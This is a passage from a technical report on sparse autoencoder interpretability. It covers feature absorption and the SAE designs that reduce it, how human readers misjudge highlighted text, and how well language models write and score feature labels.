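Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Rates were higher in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. The metric probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where the main feature is weakly active or where several features share the absorbed information. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating at the word itself has little effect.

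A later benchmark, SAEBench, removed that restriction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench replaces the ablation with a direct measure of how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction. The same paper gives an example unrelated to spelling, in which a feature for Asia leaves out India because India has its own feature.

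*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 on SAEBench's first-letter tests for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token. First letters may be an extreme case because every single-word feature implies one, so this rate doesn't mean that a typical feature misses half of the text that fits it.

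### SAEs that discourage absorption

A Matryoshka SAE removes much of the incentive by requiring its first features to rebuild the hidden state without the rest. Bussmann and colleagues used nested groups of features, the smallest with 2,048. If an S feature in the smallest group were inactive at "short", a "short" feature outside the group could not make up for it, and the group's reconstruction would be worse. The absorption rate fell to 0.05. Reconstruction was slightly less accurate overall, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

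They also followed a feature for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, it activated on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general one did not activate on that word. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a general feature that still activated on "Lily".

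*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary design and adds a penalty computed over many tokens together. For each feature, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of squared activations across the batch. For nine words like "sun" and one "short", the ordinary penalty is 11 with separate features and 10.41 with absorption, so it favors absorption. The new penalty is √10 + 1, or 4.16, with separate features and √9 + √2, or 4.41, with absorption, so it favors separate features. The actual method applies this penalty only to pairs of features with similar directions, so that unrelated features don't merge.

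The reversal requires the broad concept to be common or strong enough compared with the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that their condition held for 88% of the absorption pairs they checked. In their main comparison, the method had the lowest absorption of any design that matched an ordinary SAE at reconstructing hidden states. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption but poorer reconstruction.

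*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter solution, in which a specific feature can be active only if its assigned parent is active too. If the S feature is the parent of the "short" feature, the "short" feature can't replace it. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, although more features than usual were never active.

New highlights that fill gaps in a map may not be meaningful. In one Tree SAE, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether the broad feature's direction helps represent the specific concept.

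Features also miss cases for reasons other than absorption. In the sensitivity tests by Tian, Tian and Hu, Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they grew. On Gemma, half of the features in the largest Matryoshka SAEs failed the filters, compared with 42% for BatchTopK. Perhaps the broader features in Matryoshka SAEs depend on more context than a short excerpt contains.

### Finding out why a word is white

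When the watermelon feature is inactive on the birthday contest, the first thing to check is whether the label is too broad. If the feature is active on melons in recipes and markets but not on watermelon lip balm, watermelon-pink paint or eating contests, it may represent watermelons as food for sale or cooking. The texts where it is inactive then show how to narrow the label. Tests that use text written from a label are especially prone to failing because the label is too broad. Writing the text from real excerpts reduces this problem, but 15 excerpts may still share a property that the writing model does not reproduce.

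The new text may also lack the real trigger, particularly for rare features. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested 1,998 features with eight generated texts each. For 11.6% of the features, none of the eight texts produced an activation above the threshold. The method succeeded for 42% of the rarest tenth of features, 74% of the next tenth and 91% to 98% of each remaining tenth. The failing features were active a median of 2,760 times in the searched text, with peaks far above the threshold, so plenty of text would have activated them, but the method didn't generate it.

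The failure rate also depends on how strongly a feature must activate to count as a success. In the same experiment, the rate rose to 24.6% when a text had to produce at least half of the feature's highest activation in the dataset. Tian, Tian and Hu count any activation as a success, so a feature could score 1.0 while activating only weakly on the new texts.

A researcher could look for a missing trigger by starting with a real excerpt that activates the feature and changing it step by step into the text that did not. If the activation disappears when the opening is shortened, the feature needs more context. If it disappears when "market" is changed to "birthday", the label is probably too broad.

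When neither change explains the gap, the other features active at "watermelon" are worth checking next. A feature for eating contests, for example, might have absorbed the watermelon direction. Similarity between the contest feature's direction and the watermelon direction is a clue but not proof, and it can be as low as the 0.12 for "short". Ablation gives stronger evidence. If removing the contest feature makes the model worse at predicting words related to watermelons, and removing only its watermelon component has the same effect, then the contest feature was carrying the watermelon information.

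The activation may also have fallen just below the threshold, as happens when a topic feature turns on and off within a passage. In tests on artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some SAE features were active for a concept alone but not alongside a second concept. The effect was mild, and most features behaved as expected. Comparing the encoder's pre-threshold sum for "watermelon" alone with its sum in the contest text would show whether this had happened.

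Finally, the model may not represent the concept at that word. A probe can help test this because it doesn't depend on how the SAE divides up the hidden state. If a probe that works well on other watermelon texts also fails on the contest text, the cause may be the model rather than the SAE. Such a probe is easy to build for first letters but much harder for a concept like sarcasm, where people disagree about the right labels.

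Feature pages could make this work easier by showing, beside the top examples, a few texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. They could also list the other features active at the word where a reader would expect a highlight. For feature 6510, the page would show "short" without a highlight and list feature 1085 next to it.

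## How people and language models read highlighted text

Readers can misjudge an activation map even when its colours are correct and the texts on the page are well chosen. How much a word seems to matter to a person depends partly on its length and on the colours next to it. Language models often write the labels on feature pages. They receive the highlights as markers or numbers in a prompt and make mistakes of their own.

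The two studies of human readers described here used heat maps of word importance, which show attribution rather than activation. The colour shows how much each word supposedly contributed to a model's decision. No participant saw an SAE feature. Similar errors seem likely with activation maps, because both displays put a stronger colour behind words with higher numbers, but this is an inference.

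### Long words and unlikely words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words highlighted in varying strengths of red. The supposed model judged whether each review was positive or negative. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers chose the colours at random, so a long word was no more likely to be dark red than a short one, and any tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the readers.

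Across 7,500 ratings, colour had by far the largest effect. At the same colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the coloured box, which is wider behind a longer word. The length effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but it is small compared with the effect of colour (the test statistics were 4.2 and 729). The study estimates effects on the internal scale of its statistical model, which doesn't convert directly into points out of seven.

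Word length also mattered in two other experiments. In one, 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task. In the other, 60 new participants rated English reviews coloured using integrated gradients, a common attribution method, rather than at random.

Participants' own opinions also affected their ratings. In the first experiment, they rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour justified. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 and wrote that it was unclear why a full stop would matter. This could be a serious problem for activation maps of topic features, which often highlight commas and conjunctions. A reader who finds an orange comma implausible may ignore the feature's strongest activation.

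Ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, at least in the two English experiments. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were a deeper red. If people read activation maps the same way, they will still judge a word partly against the others in its excerpt, even when a page uses one colour scale for all its excerpts.

In the last experiment, participants saw some sentences with small bars, the same width for every word, instead of coloured backgrounds. With these bars, the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of a word's rank within the sentence remained. A version that adjusted the colours to cancel the predicted errors removed a drift in ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. Bars are easy to draw and would be worth offering on feature pages, particularly for features that highlight punctuation.

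### The colours next door

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked the same question about 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of their 100 participants, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw colours from SHAP, another attribution method. They tested whether the neighbouring word's colour helped predict a rating after accounting for the rated word's own colour, length and other properties. They treated neighbours that form a common phrase with the word, as in "ice hockey", separately from unrelated neighbours.

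| Neighbour (random colours) | Effect of a stronger colour on the neighbour | p |
|---|---|---|
| Left, unrelated | lowers the word's rating | 0.002 |
| Right, unrelated | lowers the word's rating | 0.049 |
| Left, same phrase | raises the word's rating if its own colour is moderate | 0.038 |
| Right, same phrase | none detected | 0.58 |

Two of these results are only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With four tests, a strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and only the result in the first row would remain significant. In the SHAP experiment, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within phrases it was the right-hand neighbour that raised or lowered them. The study gives decent evidence that neighbouring colours affect ratings, but only weak evidence about which neighbour has which effect.

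If the phrase effect carries over to activation maps, it would make some of the misreadings described earlier worse. In the climate passage from Llama 3.1 8B, a reader who sees "climate change" as a unit would give the highlight on "change" more weight than its colour warrants, even though the attribution method traced that activation to "climate".

Comparisons in which people label or rate real features can be very small. In a July 2024 report, the research group EleutherAI compared language models' labels for 350 features of a GPT-2 SAE with labels that one of its researchers wrote for 35, and found the two kinds of label similar. Two of the paper's authors rated the labels from Liu and colleagues' agent, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings.

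### How a language model receives the highlights

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received each text as a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by the neuron's activation. EleutherAI instead kept the text whole and put markers around the active tokens, as in "The ferry left the old <<harbour>> at dawn". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses the same markers and adds the activation values after each example. Its pipeline gives 40 examples of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B and asks for a short description.

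The choice between numbers and markers makes little difference to label quality. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested labels for SAE features with their framework *FADE* and found that labels written from numbers scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher on each of three measures. In Paulo's pipeline, leaving out the activation values lowered the median scores by at most 0.01.

The instructions may matter more. Puri and colleagues told the model to focus "exclusively on the tokens that activate" and to ignore the wider sentence "unless absolutely necessary". One sample answer in their prompt is "Presence of the word 'all'". This works well for features that respond to a single word, which are common. But the Gemma feature that is active at "soundness" and "flawless" only after "Despite" would have just those two words marked, and a model that followed the instructions would describe them and leave out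 "Despite". For a topic feature active at commas, the model would answer "commas" and miss the topic.

Another rule in the prompt states that activations depend only on preceding words and that descriptions should not rely on later ones. The claim about activations is correct, but the rule discourages the most useful description of the feature named Say "capital", which concerns the word the model being studied is about to produce.

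The experiments in *FADE* vary the input format, the number of examples and the model, but not these instructions, so we can only infer from the wording how the instructions affect labels. In one of the paper's cases, a feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its word-level label, "belt", left out the idiom. Text that a language model wrote from that label did not reliably activate the feature.

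EleutherAI describes a feature whose highlights fell on function words and punctuation. At first, Llama 3 70B found no interesting pattern in the preceding tokens. After receiving the list of tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", it changed its description to female pronouns. The highlighted words gave almost no clue to this, and more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped.

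### Top examples or the whole range

A label also depends on which activations the model is given. In one case from Paulo and colleagues, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The broader label identified text that activated the feature with an accuracy of 0.93, against 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature seems to respond largely to a string of letters, so someone who saw only the strongest examples would have mistaken it for a concept.

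A second feature had the opposite problem. The model produced a label about food and leftovers from the feature's top examples, with an accuracy of 0.89. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, the weaker ones obscured the pattern, and it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles. That description had an accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5.

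On average, labels written from examples across the whole activation range scored better, partly because the test excerpts also came from the whole range. EleutherAI says the same of its own similar result. A test that used only strong activations would have favoured the narrow labels. A reasonable compromise is to show both kinds of example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

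### Three ways to score a label

Researchers usually test a label by giving it to a language model, called the scorer, along with text the label's author has not seen. There are three common tests.

- *Simulation*: the scorer predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.
- *Detection*: the scorer decides which excerpts activate the feature.
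- *Fuzzing*: the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some excerpts the marks are on the wrong tokens.

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test has two excerpts that activate it, "They don't stop for lunch" and "We won't stop the music", and two that don't, "Rain fell on the hills" and "Her cat sleeps all day". Suppose also that each word is one token and that the scorer applies every label perfectly. The detection and fuzzing scores are each the average of the accuracy on the activating excerpts and the accuracy on the others. In the fuzzing test, "stop" is marked in each activating excerpt, and a random word is marked in each of the others.

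| Label | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "don't" or "won't" before "stop" (wrong word) | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The broad label scores 1.00 on all three tests because no inactive excerpt is a counterexample to it. If "The bus stop is closed" replaces the sentence about the cat, the simulation score falls to 0.79 and the detection score to 0.75. The fuzzing score stays at 1.00 unless the random mark lands on "stop". Random text rarely contains such a sentence, so all three tests tend to miss labels that are too broad.

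The narrow label loses points only because one excerpt contains "won't". If every test excerpt came from the top of the range and contained "don't", the narrow label would also score 1.00. Detection can't reveal the error in the last row, because that row's label picks out the right excerpts and detection doesn't test position.

Scores for real labels differ in the same way. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it describes the active words well but could apply to almost any sentence. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell marked addresses from other marked text, but it could not predict which parts of an address would be active.

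Testing a label on inactive excerpts that resemble the active ones can reveal that the label is too broad. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 excerpts in which that feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also has two language models from different companies write labels and test only each other's.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of how well labels for 81 features fitted about 700 excerpts. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The top rating was for labels that described the activation of the tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests, so some of its lead may come from the study's design. A label that misses an earlier trigger could also score well both with human raters and on the fuzzing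 test.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels by simulation. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that human labels were better. But about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 neurons (0.6%) had labels that scored at least 0.8. By GPT-4's assessment, those labels accounted for most of the behaviour in the neurons' top examples.

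Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these best labels. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put each word or phrase into a sentence to see whether it activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the label.

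The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the words that activated them fitted their labels. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively. In this report, they are the neuron's sensitivity and specificity for the concept in its label. The F1 score, which combines them, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to neurons at random. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active at "Wednesday" in one sentence but not at "Thursday" in another.

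Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. Weak activations often have little to do with a label, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so a higher threshold might have given a better figure than 50%. A higher threshold could not have improved the 64%, because neurons that were inactive on words that fit the label would still be inactive.

Within this group, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a more accurate label (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). This is partly because GPT-4's score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The error can lower the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

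The audit also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses for a concept. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on one prompt, recorded some neurons' activations, and inserted them while the model processed another. For example, if a group of neurons represents years, inserting its activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks covered unit conversion, comparison of numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

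When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by GPT-4's labels and scores, swapping them changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Only the labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept's words had much larger effects. This second method had an advantage because it used the test prompts to select neurons, but it still shows that choosing by label missed more influential neurons. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so some of the failure may come from using individual neurons as units rather than from GPT-4's reading of the highlights.

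### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

Labels have improved with newer language models and SAE features, but less than one might expect. Puri and colleagues score each label on four measures. *Clarity* is whether text written from the label activates the feature more than ordinary text does, which is related to the sensitivity tests described earlier. *Responsiveness* is whether natural text that fits the label activates the feature more than text that doesn't. *Purity* is whether strong activations occur only on text that fits. *Faithfulness* is how far steering the feature makes the model produce text about the labelled concept.

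| Measure | Labels by GPT-4o | Labels by Llama 3.3 70B | Labels by Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Responsiveness | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Purity | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

These figures are for an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. More capable models write labels that predict activations better, but GPT-4o does only modestly better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and faithfulness is low for all of them. Labels made directly from the output-token list had higher faithfulness than labels made from top examples (0.29 against 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57), as we would expect if highlights mainly show what activates a feature. Labels were also less accurate for a larger SAE with about 65,000 features, perhaps because its features are more specific and harder to describe.

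Puri and colleagues also looked at labels for Llama neurons that another group had selected for high simulation scores. Many of these neurons had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the average neuron in the sample, so choosing labels by simulation score alone could favour neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

A feature's score may also change when the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that the differences between features are the same in every repetition, and a value near 0 means that which features score well is mostly luck. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M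 and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of activating excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

When the researchers used a new sample of excerpts, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance. Fuzzing scores changed substantially even when the researchers just rephrased the label. The average over all features was much steadier, so a stable average doesn't show that the individual scores are reliable.

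Some of this instability may come from the small test. Each dataset had 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, and about half of the Apertus features had fewer than ten activating excerpts. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, which should give steadier scores and may help explain why fuzzing did well in their comparison with human ratings. The measure would also be low if all the features were about equally easy to label, because there would be few real differences to detect.

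Scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for features of GPT-2 small. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating excerpts and 3.6 in inactive ones. A simple rule given the number of marks in the inactive excerpts, but not the label, scored 0.969, while the language models given the label scored 0.838. A version of the rule that was not given the number in advance scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844.

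The counting rule's success doesn't show that the language models were counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the rule fell to chance, but the Llama model's score changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the shortcut had changed which features or SAEs scored better. Even so, a score of 0.84 is not a reliable grade for the label when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. The random controls are a separate reason for caution, because their labels often scored nearly as well as those of trained SAEs.

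As a remedy, Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score possible without the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen cut new excerpts at random positions so that the strongest activation was not always in the middle. A commercial model called Jev then predicted the activations from the labels. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when it received another feature's label. The labels clearly helped Jev predict where the features were active, but much of the variation from token to token remained unexplained.
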